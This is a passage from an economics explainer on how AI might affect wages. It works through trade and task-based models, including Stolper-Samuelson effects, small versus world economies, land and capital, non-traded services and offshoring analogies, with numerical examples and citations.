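It seems to break the law of supply and demand, until one looks at what the country produces. At unchanged wages each industry keeps its old hiring mix, which is three skilled workers for every two unskilled in services, and one skilled worker for every six unskilled in garments. Only one division of labor then employs all 100 units of skilled and all 100 of unskilled labor:

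| | Skilled labor before | Skilled labor after | Unskilled labor before | Unskilled labor after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 37.5 | 93.75 | 25 | 62.5 | 2.5 times |
| Garments | 12.5 | 6.25 | 75 | 37.5 | Half |

These are the shifts that Rybczynski's theorem predicts. The country sells its extra services abroad and buys garments with the proceeds.

Total human pay stays at 141.4, and the AI's owners earn 70.7. Apart from those owners, people therefore gain nothing from AI in this case, whereas they gained 8.6 baskets when AI arrived everywhere.

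Although wages are stable, half of the unskilled garment workers have to move to jobs in services, which the model assumes they can do instantly and at no cost. When AI arrives everywhere, no unskilled workers change industry, and all the adjustment is in pay. A stable average wage in a trading country is therefore poor evidence that AI has not affected its workers.

Krugman's *But For, As If, and So What* (1996) combines the two results by treating a change in a closed economy's labor supply as two steps. Output first shifts at the old prices, and then prices change until households want what firms make. His example adds skilled workers and removes unskilled ones so that income stays the same, but the same steps work for AI. After the first step, the world would be making 2.5 times as many services and half as many garments, while its households, now 50 percent richer at the old prices,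 would want 1.5 times as much of each. A small country could export the extra services, but the world as a whole can't, so services get cheaper and skilled pay falls too.

A small country can absorb only a limited number of AI workers before its wages change. With 100 AI workers it has three units of skilled labor for every two of unskilled, which is the mix that services use, and its last garment factory closes. After that only the zero-profit condition for services remains. One equation can't determine two wages, so wages begin to depend on the quantities of labor. The skilled wage is then inversely proportional to the fourth root of $S/U$. At 150 AI workers it's 7 percent below where it started, and the unskilled wage is 24 percent higher. The skilled loss is far smaller than the 50 percent that the same number of AI workers causes worldwide, because the price of services hasn't dropped.

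With more than two goods, Haskel describes a curve with several flat stretches. As its skilled labor grows, a country stops making its least skill-intensive product and starts making a more skill-intensive one, and wages change with each switch. For a stretch to be flat, he says, the country must make at least as many traded goods as it has factors of production.

Few countries are small in the strict sense. Baldwin and colleagues give a formula for the elasticity of demand that a country faces on the world market:

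$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon^{*} + (1-\delta)\,\eta^{*}}{\delta}$$

Here δ is the country's share of world supply, ε* is how strongly customers everywhere respond to price, and η* is how strongly producers in other countries do. In the reference economy ε* is 1 and η* works out to 3, so a country that supplies a tenth of the world faces an elasticity of 37, compared with 1 for the whole world. If such a country, with a tenth of the world's workers, gets as many AI workers as it has skilled people, the world's skilled labor grows by 10 percent. Skilled pay then falls by 4.7 percent in every country, including those without AI, because they all trade at the same prices.

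### AI that makes workers more productive

Suppose instead that AI is a tool that lets each skilled worker do the work of two, and that the workers keep everything they earn with it. If the whole world gets the tool, there are again 100 effective units of skilled labor, and each unit again earns 1.00. Each skilled worker now sells two units, so their pay rises from 1.414 to 2.00, a gain of 41 percent. Unskilled workers' pay rises by the same percentage, so the premium stays at 2.

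| | Skilled pay | Unskilled pay | All human pay | AI owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.41 | 0.71 | 141.4 | 0 |
| 50 AI workers, whole world | 1.00 | 1.00 | 150.0 | 50.0 |
| 50 AI workers, one small country | 1.41 | 0.71 | 141.4 | 70.7 |
| Tool that doubles skilled work, whole world | 2.00 | 1.00 | 200.0 | 0 |
| Tool that doubles skilled work, one small country | 2.83 | 0.71 | 212.1 | 0 |

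As with the bookkeepers earlier, the only worldwide difference between the tool and the AI workers is who gets the 50 that the extra work earns. If the tool's seller charged each skilled worker 1.00 to use it, the worker would be left with 1.00, and the outcome would be exactly the same as with the AI workers. In this model, augmentation protects skilled workers only to the extent that they keep the pay for the extra work.

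Even a free tool can hurt its users if customers and employers have little use for more of what they do. The effect on wages depends on the aggregate elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor, which accounts for both firms changing their hiring mix and customers changing what they buy. In the reference economy, it equals three-quarters of the elasticity within industries plus one-quarter of the elasticity of demand, calculated from the formulas of Baldwin and colleagues. If it is above 1, a tool for skilled workers raises the skill premium. Between 0.5 and 1, skilled workers gain, but less than unskilled workers do. Below 0.5, skilled workers' pay falls. At 0.4, for example, a tool that makes them 10 percent more productive lowers their pay by about 2.5 percent.

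### Does the industry or the kind of worker decide?

In the 1990s economists were trying to explain why the pay gap between skilled and unskilled Americans had widened, and they disagreed about how to look for the effects of technology. Labor economists checked whether new technology favored skilled workers, whatever industry they were in, while trade economists checked which industries were becoming more productive. Haskel traces the difference to their models, because labor economists mostly had in mind an economy with a single industry and trade economists had in mind one with several.

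With two industries, the skill premium obeys this equation:

$$\Delta\ln\frac{w_s}{w_u} = \frac{\Delta\ln(p_1/p_2) + \Delta\ln(A_1/A_2)}{\theta_1-\theta_2}$$

Here A is an industry's total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all its inputs combined, and θ is skilled labor's share of its costs. Higher productivity in services raises the premium just as a higher price does, because both make services more profitable and so increase demand for skilled workers. The equation has no term for which workers the technology helps.

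Suppose that in one small country a design tool doubles what each skilled garment worker can do but is no use to skilled workers in services. At fixed world prices, unskilled pay rises by 30 percent and skilled pay falls by 8 percent, even for the workers who use the tool. This happens because the tool cuts the cost of making garments, so garment firms expand, and they mainly need unskilled workers.

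Edward Leamer, who argued the trade economists' side, calculated in *In Search of Stolper-Samuelson Effects on U.S. Wages* what American productivity growth in the 1970s would have done to pay if prices hadn't responded. The wages of nonproduction workers, a rough stand-in for skilled ones, would have had to double, and those of production workers would have had to fall by 60 percent. Nothing on that scale happened, which makes fixed prices look like a poor assumption for an economy as big as America's.

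In *Technology, trade and factor prices* (*Journal of International Economics*, 2000), Paul Krugman argued that trade economists were using the wrong thought experiment. He held that the kind of worker a technology favors matters for relative wages unless the change happens only in one small open economy. The United States was not small, and other countries were getting the same technology.

If the whole world gets the garment-design tool, the result changes in line with Krugman's argument. Garments become 16 percent cheaper relative to services, which exactly cancels the advantage to garment firms. The premium stays at 2, and everyone's real pay rises by 9 percent. A technology that shifts ten cents of every dollar of an industry's costs from skilled to unskilled workers lowers the premium from 2 to 1.64, whether the industry is services or garments.

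Davis had already seen in 1996 that Leamer was describing a local change in a small country, while Krugman was describing a global change in a large one. The example of the 50 AI workers shows why this matters. They add to one kind of labor without raising productivity in either industry. In one small country, prices don't change either, so the equation correctly gives no change in the premium. Worldwide, the equation still holds, but the relative price of services falls by 29 percent, and dividing the logarithm of that change by 0.5 shows that the premium halves. Leamer and Krugman could both use the same equation, but they disagreed about whether prices stay fixed while technology changes.

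Krugman isn't entirely right, though, because the industry can matter even when prices move. Haskel objects that Krugman's result leaves out the direct effect of higher productivity on an industry's profits, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of the falling price. In Baldwin and colleagues' formulas, the balance depends on the elasticity of demand. If services everywhere become 10 percent more productive and the elasticity is exactly 1, the premium doesn't change. With an elasticity of 3 it rises by about 7 percent, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it falls by about 3 percent. The two effects cancel in the reference economy because its elasticity was set to 1 for convenience. Customers also switch more readily between narrow categories, such as tax advice and bookkeeping, than between services and clothes, so the answer can depend on how finely an analyst divides the economy.

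Leamer and Krugman also argued over whether economists can treat imports as extra workers by counting the labor used to make them. Modelling AI as an endowment relies on a similar step from quantities of labor to wages. Leamer (1996), in *What's the Use of Factor Contents?*, called such counts virtually useless unless, among other things, tastes and technologies are log-linear, which means Cobb-Douglas. The reference economy meets that condition by construction, so its results don't answer his objection. Krugman replied in his 1996 note that the condition isn't needed with two factors, because the separate elasticities matter only through the aggregate elasticity. An analyst can divide the change in the ratio of skilled to unskilled labor by that elasticity to estimate the effect on relative wages, and then try a range of values for the elasticity. He conceded that with more factors, the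 relative pay of any two can depend on the supply of the others. His reply seems right for two kinds of labor, though the result depends on an elasticity that nobody knows precisely.

The global version is the better guide to what AI will do to wages, since firms in many countries can rent the same models at the same time. The small-country version is still the right one for a single government deciding how to respond. Suppose the rest of the world adopts AI as in the reference economy, and one small country with 50 skilled and 100 unskilled workers bans it. Services still get cheaper on the world market. The country keeps making both goods, so its wages follow world prices, and skilled pay drops to 1.00 as it does elsewhere. Half the skilled workers in its services industry move to garments, and the country imports services that AI abroad helped to produce. The ban therefore doesn't protect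 anyone's pay, unless some of those services can't be traded across borders.

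## Adding capital, land and goods that are not traded

In the reference economy, people supply both inputs. The price of each good is an average of the two wages, so at least one group of workers always has a wage that keeps up with prices. This is no longer guaranteed when production also uses land, buildings and machines, because their owners can collect the gain while every worker loses.

### AI that replaces every kind of worker

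Suppose a country makes one good from labor and land. Workers always receive two-thirds of its income and landowners one-third, so output is proportional to $L^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, where L is labor and T is land. The country has 100 workers who earn 2 each, and its landowners collect 100. Then 100 AI workers arrive that can do any job a person can.

The wage is proportional to the cube root of T/L, so doubling the labor on the same land lowers the wage by 21 percent. The return on land is proportional to the two-thirds power of L/T, so it rises by 59 percent.

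| | Pay per worker | All workers | Landowners | AI owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.00 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 AI workers | 1.59 | 159 | 159 | 159 |
| 100 AI workers and twice the land | 2.00 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Workers lose 41 and landowners gain 59, so people other than the AI's owners gain about 17.5 in total. If every worker owned an equal share of the land, they would all be better off.

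Workers lose less overall if AI can do only skilled work. Suppose skilled workers, unskilled workers and landowners each receive a third of income, and AI doubles the supply of skilled labor alone. Skilled pay falls by 37 percent, while unskilled pay and the return on land both rise by 26 percent. Human workers' total pay falls by about 5.5 percent, compared with 21 percent when AI can do both kinds of work.

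The wage formula in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) has the same form. Its labor input includes the work that machines do, although firms pay people only for the tasks people still perform. In the formula, automation can also raise productivity across the whole economy. In the land example, AI would have to raise productivity by 26 percent to cancel the fall in wages.

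The 21 percent fall in the wage also depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and land. With an elasticity of 0.5 the wage would fall by 44 percent, and with an elasticity of 2 by 10 percent.

In the last row of the table, wages recover completely because each unit of labor has as much land to work with as before. Nobody can double the world's land, but people can build more factories and machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages keep rising only if capital accumulates fast enough relative to automation, and otherwise they collapse. A small country may not have to wait for its own savings to grow. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes that firms can rent capital from abroad at a fixed world rate. If capital were the only input besides labor, it would flow in until the wage returned to its old level, but the world as a whole has nowhere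 else to rent capital from.

### The machinery question in 1821

Economists have worried for two centuries that machines could hurt workers. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that they would not, but he withdrew the claim two years later. In the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that substituting machines for people is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

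Ricardo had believed that a machine makes goods cheaper and frees capital, which then employs the displaced workers elsewhere. His new example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, and the capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his £2,000 profit, he is as rich as before but has only £5,500 left for wages, so he can hire 58 percent less labor. He has no reason to avoid this, since his profit hasn't changed.

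In the land example, wages fall because labor becomes plentiful, whereas here workers lose their jobs because money that used to pay them is now tied up in a machine. Another of Ricardo's cases is closer to that of the AI workers. In it, a farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would earn more if he took the food that supports 50 of them and fed it to horses.

Ricardo didn't want governments to discourage machinery. He expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more and eventually hire more people, and he warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad.

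Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, describes this in modern terms as capital-biased technological change, which can push wages down even while national income rises. He adds that economists still debate whether machinery hurt British workers, partly because the data are poor. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that cotton weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

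### Three inputs and two goods

With many inputs, part of the Stolper-Samuelson theorem survives. Ethier (2014), in *Some of the Theorems of International Trade with Many Goods and Factors*, which first appeared in 1974, asks how far the two-good theorems generalize, as did Ronald Jones and José Scheinkman. The part that survives is that a change in one good's price always leaves some factor a real loser and another a real winner. The proof, as in MIT's *Factor Proportion Theory (II)* (2013), a set of lecture slides, needs only the zero-profit condition:

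$$\hat p_g = \sum_f \theta_{fg}\,\hat w_f$$

Hats stand for percentage changes, and θ is factor f's share of the cost of good g. The change in a good's price is therefore a weighted average of the changes in what its inputs earn. If furniture gets 10 percent cheaper, the pay of at least one input used to make it must fall by 10 percent or more, and that input's owner is worse off whatever they buy. Some of the inputs whose pay falls are also used in other industries. Prices there haven't changed, so another input in those industries must earn more.

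We can't tell who loses from the proof, and we can no longer tell from factor intensity either. Suppose furniture makers pay 20 percent of their costs to designers and 80 percent to general workers, while farms pay 20 percent to general workers and 80 percent to landowners. Half the general workers are in each industry and can switch, but designers can only work in furniture and land can only be used for farming. Economists call this a specific-factors model, because some inputs cannot leave their industry.

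| | Designers | General workers | Landowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture gets 10% cheaper | −18% | −8% | +2% |
| AI doubles the supply of design work, prices unchanged | −37% | +12% | −3% |

Furniture is the labor-intensive good, so in a model with two factors a fall in its price would cut general workers' pay by more than 10 percent. Here their pay falls by 8 percent. They can afford slightly more furniture but less food, so whether they are worse off depends on what they buy. The designers, who account for only a fifth of the industry's costs and cannot move to another industry, are certain to lose.

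In the reference economy, a small country could take in 50 AI workers without wages changing. In the second row of this table, the country is also small and faces fixed world prices, but everyone's pay changes. Two prices are enough to determine two wages but not three incomes, which is why Haskel required at least as many traded goods as factors.

The model suits the first years after a shock, when few people have had time to retrain. Over decades more inputs can move, and the earlier results become a better guide. Jones and Kierzkowski studied an intermediate case, in which each factor can work in only two neighboring industries. A paralegal might move into insurance claims but not into nursing.

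### When goods switch factor intensity

All four theorems assume that the same good is the labor-intensive one at any wage. Hazari, Lai and Mohan (2025), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, show that AI can break this assumption. They use a production function from Jones and Manuelli:

$$X = A K_i + F(L, K_g)$$

AI capital, $K_i$, produces output by itself, while people, $L$, produce the same output with ordinary capital, $K_g$. For example, driverless cabs and cabs with drivers can serve the same passengers.

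Suppose steel mills have $200,000 of equipment per worker, call centers have $10,000, and a poor country with many workers exports call-center services. If a call center then replaces its 100 employees with five people and $2 million of AI equipment, it has $400,000 of capital per worker, twice as much as a steel mill. Call centers are now more capital-intensive than steel mills, so rich countries start to export call-center services and the poor country may end up exporting steel. Economists call this switch a factor-intensity reversal. It can produce a Leontief paradox, in which a country with a lot of capital per worker exports goods that use less capital per worker than its imports do.

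A reversal also changes who loses from a price cut. Cheaper call-center services hurt workers relative to the owners of capital before the switch, but hurt the owners of capital afterwards. An analyst still using the old ranking would therefore identify the wrong group as the loser.

*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) suggests that developing countries could lose their advantage in labor-intensive exports because of reversals. It cites Kiyota and Kurokawa, who found reversals in data on Japanese prefectures, but this doesn't show that AI causes them. The prediction also depends on the choice of factor discussed earlier. If the analyst counts the call center's AI as labor in effective units, answering calls is still labor-intensive and there is no reversal.

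### Goods that don't cross borders

Home care, haircuts and restaurant meals have no world price, so their prices depend partly on local incomes. This can make the pay of all workers rise or fall together.

Suppose a small country has 100 identical workers, who produce either a traded good or home care. The traded good sells at a fixed world price, and its costs are two-thirds labor and one-third land. Home care needs only labor. Everyone spends half their income on each good. Before AI, 60 people work in care and 40 in the traded industry. Then AI workers arrive that can do all the work in the traded industry but can't provide care.

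At first, AI pushes people out of the traded industry and into care, and pay falls in both. The last person leaves the traded industry when there are 67 AI workers, and by then the wage, measured in baskets of the two goods, has fallen 8 percent. After that, people no longer compete with AI, and extra AI raises their pay because the landowners and AI owners who buy care keep getting richer. The wage returns to its starting level when there are 86 AI workers, and at 200 it is 32 percent above that level. If the country had both skilled and unskilled workers, and both industries employed them in the same proportions, the wages of both groups would follow the same path.

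The recovery depends on where the AI's owners spend their money. If they lived abroad and bought nothing in the country, the wage with 200 AI workers would be 24 percent below its starting point. Ricardo similarly wrote that a rich landlord who spends his income on servants employs many more people than one who buys carriages and fine furniture.

Public services work in a similar way. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, workers move freely between private firms and public services, so both pay the same wage. Teachers' pay then depends on how AI affects private firms' demand for labor, even if schools use no AI.

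Mohan and Hazari combine capital, land and non-traded goods in *Exclusion and the growth of AI technology* (2024). Their small economy has five factors and four goods. Skilled workers and capital make two traded goods, a digital one and an exported service such as films or music. Unskilled workers and land make two non-traded goods. The unskilled workers own no assets and can't use the digital good. Offline populations are still large, with only 36 percent of people in the 46 least developed countries using the internet in 2022.

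When the stock of AI capital grows, the economy makes more of the digital good and AI's owners earn more. Skilled pay doesn't change, because world prices fix it, and AI takes no one's job. But the new income raises demand for one of the non-traded goods, and its price rises relative to the other. If that good is land-intensive, landowners gain and unskilled workers lose. If it is labor-intensive, the reverse happens, and landowners may lose more than AI's owners gain.

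That conflict arises partly from how the model is built. The model fixes the prices of the digital good and one non-traded good, although nothing in the economy ties those two prices together. If AI's owners spend some of their new income on both non-traded goods, the prices of both goods should rise relative to traded goods, and unskilled workers and landowners can both gain. One group loses only if the owners' spending is skewed strongly enough toward the good that uses the other group's input.

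AI can also create wage gaps among workers in the non-traded sector who used to earn the same. In *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Intra-Sectoral Wage Inequality in an Open Economy*, Roy, Marjit and Ray Chaudhuri (2022) model unskilled workers who all earn the same wage in a traditional service. When AI becomes cheap enough, a new version of the service appears, much as app-based cabs appeared beside ordinary taxis. Workers differ in how easily they adapt to the new service, which did not affect their pay before. Those above a cutoff move to it and earn more. Someone who needs half as many hours per ride as the worker at the cutoff earns twice as much. The new service also draws capital away from the old one, which lowers the pay of those who stay.

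The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. Roy and colleagues date the arrival of AI in 59 countries by a break in the growth of internet use. In many of these countries, that break falls in the 1990s. Among countries with a statistically significant change, inequality rose in 12 of 17 developing countries and 7 of 23 rich ones. Roy and colleagues also report that inequality is lower where more people are online, but they interpret this as a sign that AI widens wage gaps.

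### Intelligence and physical work

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) discusses wages over time more than the other models do. It divides the economy by the kind of work, not by what countries trade. The intelligence sector covers all work a person could do remotely, and the physical sector covers work that must be done in person, including surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector uses labor and its own kind of capital. People move freely between the sectors, so they all earn the same wage.

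The two sectors' outputs are complements, with an elasticity of 0.6. Better recipes help a restaurant only up to a point, because somebody still has to cook. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, output grows, which raises wages, but people crowd into physical work, which lowers them. If labor and capital within the physical sector also have an elasticity of 0.6, as in the baseline, then

$$\Delta \ln w = \frac{1}{0.6}\left(\Delta \ln Y - \Delta \ln \beta\right)$$

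where w is the wage, Y is output and β is the share of people in physical work. Wages rise as long as output grows proportionally faster than that share. Solving the model with its baseline settings gives this path:

| Intelligence tasks that AI does | Output, compared with the start | Share of people in physical work | Wage, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 18% | 1.00 |
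| 30% | 3.9 | 60% | 1.34 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 92% | 1.16 |
| All | 5.8 | 100% | 1.07 |

The wage rises to an early peak and then loses most of its gain. An economist who saw only the rise would conclude that automation is good for workers.

The rise and fall of wages in the table depends on the model's parameters. Kording and Marinescu chose two of its weights to illustrate that pattern. When they raise the weight on the physical sector from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation. They take the elasticity between the sectors from studies of capital and labor in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured it directly. If it is 0.9 instead of 0.6, wages at full automation are far below their starting level. Output nearly quadruples by the table's second row because the model starts with nine units of AI for every unit of human labor.

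Other changes reduce the fall in wages. With twice as much physical capital, the wage rises higher because people who move into physical work have more equipment to use. If the stock of AI also grows during the transition, wages need not fall at all.

The formula is more useful than the path because economists can check it against employment data. When output is growing, automation can lower wages only if a rising share of people work in physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu cite a study suggesting that this hadn't happened yet, since jobs such as preparing and serving food were becoming a smaller share of employment. Many of those jobs were in firms that didn't use AI, and these firms were growing more slowly.

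## Replacing factors with tasks

A paralegal searches old cases, drafts contracts, interviews witnesses and reassures clients. AI can do much of the searching and drafting, but a frightened witness still wants to talk to a person. A model that counts AI as extra paralegals can't represent this division of work, because each unit of AI in the model does the whole job. A model with a single "skilled labor" factor is coarser still, since it groups paralegals with surgeons and civil engineers.

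The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes a finer approach by the economists Freund and Mann. They group about 20,000 tasks from O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of occupations, into 38 clusters by the skills they need. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining tasks make up more of the job, so the skills they need matter more. Of two paralegals with the same degree and title, the one who drafts quickly may lose from AI while the one who interviews well may gain.

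### Who does each task

*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the task model to Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described economic growth as capital taking over one product line after another from workers. The model breaks production into tasks that either people or capital can do, and firms choose whichever completes each task at lower cost.

Suppose a paralegal needs three hours to check a contract. At $40 an hour that costs $120, so if AI can check it for $15, the firm uses AI. The paralegal still interviews witnesses because no machine can do that at a reasonable price. The division of work also depends on wages, since the firm would go back to checking contracts by hand if paralegals' pay fell below $5 an hour.

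AI and people are perfect substitutes within a single task but not across the whole economy, because each does the tasks where it has the advantage. The overall elasticity of substitution, which the analyst had to assume in the earlier models, now depends on how many tasks would switch between people and AI after a small change in wages.

AI can take over moderately complex tasks before the simplest ones. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, rank tasks by complexity and find that capital takes over the middle of the ranking when low-skill wages are low and machines are expensive to use for simple tasks. For example, a hotel may automate its bookkeeping but still have people make the beds, because bed-making robots cost more than cleaners. As capital improves, real wages fall for the workers whose strengths are closest to those of machines, and the wages of more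 and less skilled workers rise relative to theirs. The skill premium can change direction during this process. A minimum wage makes automation of the middle less likely, since it raises the cost of leaving the simplest tasks to people.

### The wage formula

Suppose people do 60 percent of all tasks and capital, which includes AI, does the other 40 percent. The total amount of capital is fixed. Firms spend the same amount on every task, so workers receive 60 percent of income. Now AI becomes able to do another 1 percent of all tasks.

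Workers' share of income drops from 60 to 59 percent, which by itself lowers the average wage by 1.67 percent. This displacement effect occurs because the same people are now concentrated in fewer tasks, so each person's work is worth less.

Against that, the automated tasks have become cheaper. Call the cost of having a person do such a task, divided by the cost of having AI do it, *r*. For the same money firms get *r* times as much of those tasks. Output is a geometric average of all the tasks, so getting *r* times as much of 1 percent of them multiplies output by $r^{0.01}$, a rise of about 0.01 times the logarithm of *r*. This is the productivity effect. With *n* for labor's share of tasks and $\Delta a$ for the share that AI newly takes over, the wage changes by

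$$\Delta \ln w \approx \Delta a\left(\ln r - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

| Cost of AI in the newly automated tasks, compared with a person | Output | Average wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +0.7% | −1.0% | +3.2% |
| 1/5.3 | +1.7% | 0 | +4.2% |
| One-twentieth | +3.0% | +1.3% | +5.5% |

Firms adopt AI as soon as it is slightly cheaper than people, but workers gain only once it is about 5.3 times cheaper. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) find more generally that, with capital fixed, automation lowers labor's share of income and may lower wages too.

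The break-even value of $r$ rises as people do fewer of the tasks. Setting the wage change to zero gives $r = e^{1/n}$, so the threshold is about 3 when people do 90 percent of tasks and 28 when they do 30 percent. Each further step of automation therefore has to clear a higher threshold to raise wages, and multiplying the effect of one percentage point by 30 gives an estimate that is too optimistic.

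Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that barely beats people "so-so" technology. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) likewise argues that if AI beats people at a task, workers should hope it does so by a wide margin. In its example, a phone does about 500 billion multiplications in the minute that a person needs for one, and running the phone for that minute costs about 5,000 times less than the person's wage. Even a much smaller advantage would help workers. In the formula, automating one percentage point of tasks would raise wages by about 7 percent if AI did them 5,000 times more cheaply than people. Farm machines were also far better than farm workers. Agriculture employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 percent now, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold.

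But the farming example leaves out the fact that farm machinery kept improving after it had displaced the workers. When capital gets better at tasks it already does, it raises output without displacing anyone. In the 60 percent economy, making capital 10 percent more productive in its existing tasks raises the average wage by nearly 4 percent. Forecasting the effects of AI therefore requires estimating how much of the progress will extend AI to new tasks and how much will make it cheaper at its present ones.

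$\Delta a$ is also easy to get wrong, because the formula weights tasks by what firms spend on them rather than counting them equally. If AI can do a fifth of the tasks in an office's job descriptions but those tasks take up a tenth of its payroll, the displacement is a tenth.

### When only some workers lose tasks

With several groups of workers, the formula in *Tasks At Work* is

$$d\ln w_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(d\ln y - d\ln \Gamma_g\right)$$

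Here *y* is output, λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the last term is the proportion of its tasks that group *g* loses. Every group shares the productivity effect, but the displacement effect falls on the group whose tasks AI takes.

Suppose skilled and unskilled workers each do half of the 60 percent of tasks that people do, with λ equal to 1 and capital still fixed. AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks, entirely from skilled workers, at half the cost. Skilled workers lose a thirtieth of their tasks, so their pay falls by 2.6 percent, while unskilled pay rises by 0.7 percent. AI would now have to be 28 times cheaper for skilled pay to rise.

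This assumes that no skilled worker takes over an unskilled task. If the two groups could do each other's work equally well, both would lose 1.0 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues call the spread of losses from one group to the next "ripple effects". Ripple effects make AI's impact less unequal, but partly by lowering the pay of people whose tasks AI did not affect.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that firms can get any amount of capital at a constant cost. The average wage then rises whenever automation saves money, although some groups can still lose. In the last example, without ripples, skilled pay would fall by 0.5 percent and unskilled pay would rise by 2.8 percent. Fixed capital is the better assumption for a short period, and it gives worse results for workers.

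Tools that speed up workers without taking over their tasks behave like the augmenting tool in the reference economy, so when λ is low, most of the benefit goes to other people. *Tasks At Work* adds technology that creates new tasks for people, which the earlier models lacked. X-ray imaging, for example, created radiology. New tasks raise the pay of the group that performs them, because its members can spread their hours over more kinds of work. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* argues that task models focus too much on replacement, since people more often use today's AI as a tool, and develops two models in which AI takes over no tasks.

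American data from 1980 to 2016 fit the emphasis on tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country. When automation took 10 percent of a group's tasks, its pay fell 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2 percent. When new tasks added 10 percent to a group's tasks, its relative pay rose 8.5 percent and its hours rose 26 percent. Automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in pay gaps between groups, while their measures of skill-biased technology explain only a few percentage points.

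Comparing groups with one another can't show whether any of them became poorer in absolute terms, because a productivity gain that reaches all 500 groups cancels out. The result therefore doesn't show that automation "cut wages by 12 percent."

### Offshoring as a model for AI

Trade economists had already built a similar model to study work moving abroad. In *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006), making any good takes many small tasks, some harder than others to do at a distance. Firms send a task abroad when lower foreign wages outweigh the cost of coordinating the work from far away. Surprisingly, cheaper offshoring of low-skill tasks can raise the pay of low-skilled workers at home in the model.

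Suppose low-skilled workers earn $20 an hour and firms have sent a fifth of low-skill tasks abroad, paying $16 for work that would take an hour at home. An average hour of low-skill work then costs firms 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $16 = $19.20. Better communications cut the foreign cost to $12. In a small open economy that makes two goods, world prices determine what each kind of labor can cost, so the average has to return to $19.20, which requires a home wage of $21. Firms save on all the work they had already sent abroad, and competition among them passes the saving on to the workers who do the tasks that stay at home.

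This is why Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call it the "productivity effect". They describe two other effects that work against it. The relative-price effect arises in a large country, where the low-skill industry expands and pushes down the price of its product, which lowers low-skilled pay as in the Stolper-Samuelson theorem. The labor-supply effect arises when a country has more factors than goods, for instance because it makes only one good. Displaced workers then have to accept lower pay before firms will hire them all. The productivity effect is small when firms have moved little work abroad. If only 2 percent of tasks were abroad in the example, the home wage would rise by 8 cents instead of a dollar.

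The same reasoning applies when the tasks go to AI. Suppose that in the reference economy AI can do half the tasks in every skilled job, and each job needs all of its tasks done. The 50 skilled workers can then cover 100 jobs. Their pay, measured in baskets and starting from 1.41, depends on what AI charges:

| Cost of AI's half of the job, compared with a skilled person | Skilled pay if one small country has AI | Skilled pay if the whole world has AI |
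|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.89 | 1.33 |
| One-twentieth | 2.69 | 1.90 |

The top row repeats the results for 50 AI workers. As AI's cost approaches zero, the figures approach 2.83 and 2.00, the results for the tool that doubled skilled work, so the cases that looked like opposites earlier are two ends of one scale. In the small country, only the productivity effect operates, so skilled workers never lose. When the whole world has AI, services also get cheaper, and skilled workers gain only if AI costs less than 41 percent of what a person would. This means AI must be more than 2.4 times cheaper than a person, which is easier to reach than 5.3 times cheaper because AI here doesn't draw capital away from other tasks.

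Acemoglu and colleagues write that it makes no difference to an American worker whether a robot assembles a phone at home or someone assembles it in Vietnam. They add that this holds exactly only if the country pays for the foreign work with the same final good that everyone consumes. If it pays by exporting the products of particular industries, those industries grow, and wages change again. The same applies to a country that imports AI, where the fees go abroad, as Athey and Scott Morton note.

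AI also differs from offshoring in the kind of progress it makes. Cheaper communications lower the cost of all the work that firms already do abroad, and the productivity effect comes from that saving. Cheaper AI chips work the same way. But a new model that can read building plans adds a task without making existing AI work any cheaper, so it causes more displacement for a given saving. Offshoring moves work to low-wage countries, whereas firms in those countries can also buy AI, which makes the world case in the table the more likely one.

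The analogy does help explain which tasks move, which the labels "skilled" and "unskilled" don't. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg review several proposals. One is that firms can more easily offshore work that follows explicit rules, and another, from Alan Blinder, is that they can offshore any work whose result they can deliver from a distance. Blinder's test suits AI better, since language models write essays and computer code that nobody has reduced to rules. All the authors they review agree that a task's skill level is a poor guide to whether it can move. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg show that if it were no guide at all, cheaper offshoring in a large economy would act like an equal rise in the productivity of every kind of labor.

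### When AI makes a task easier

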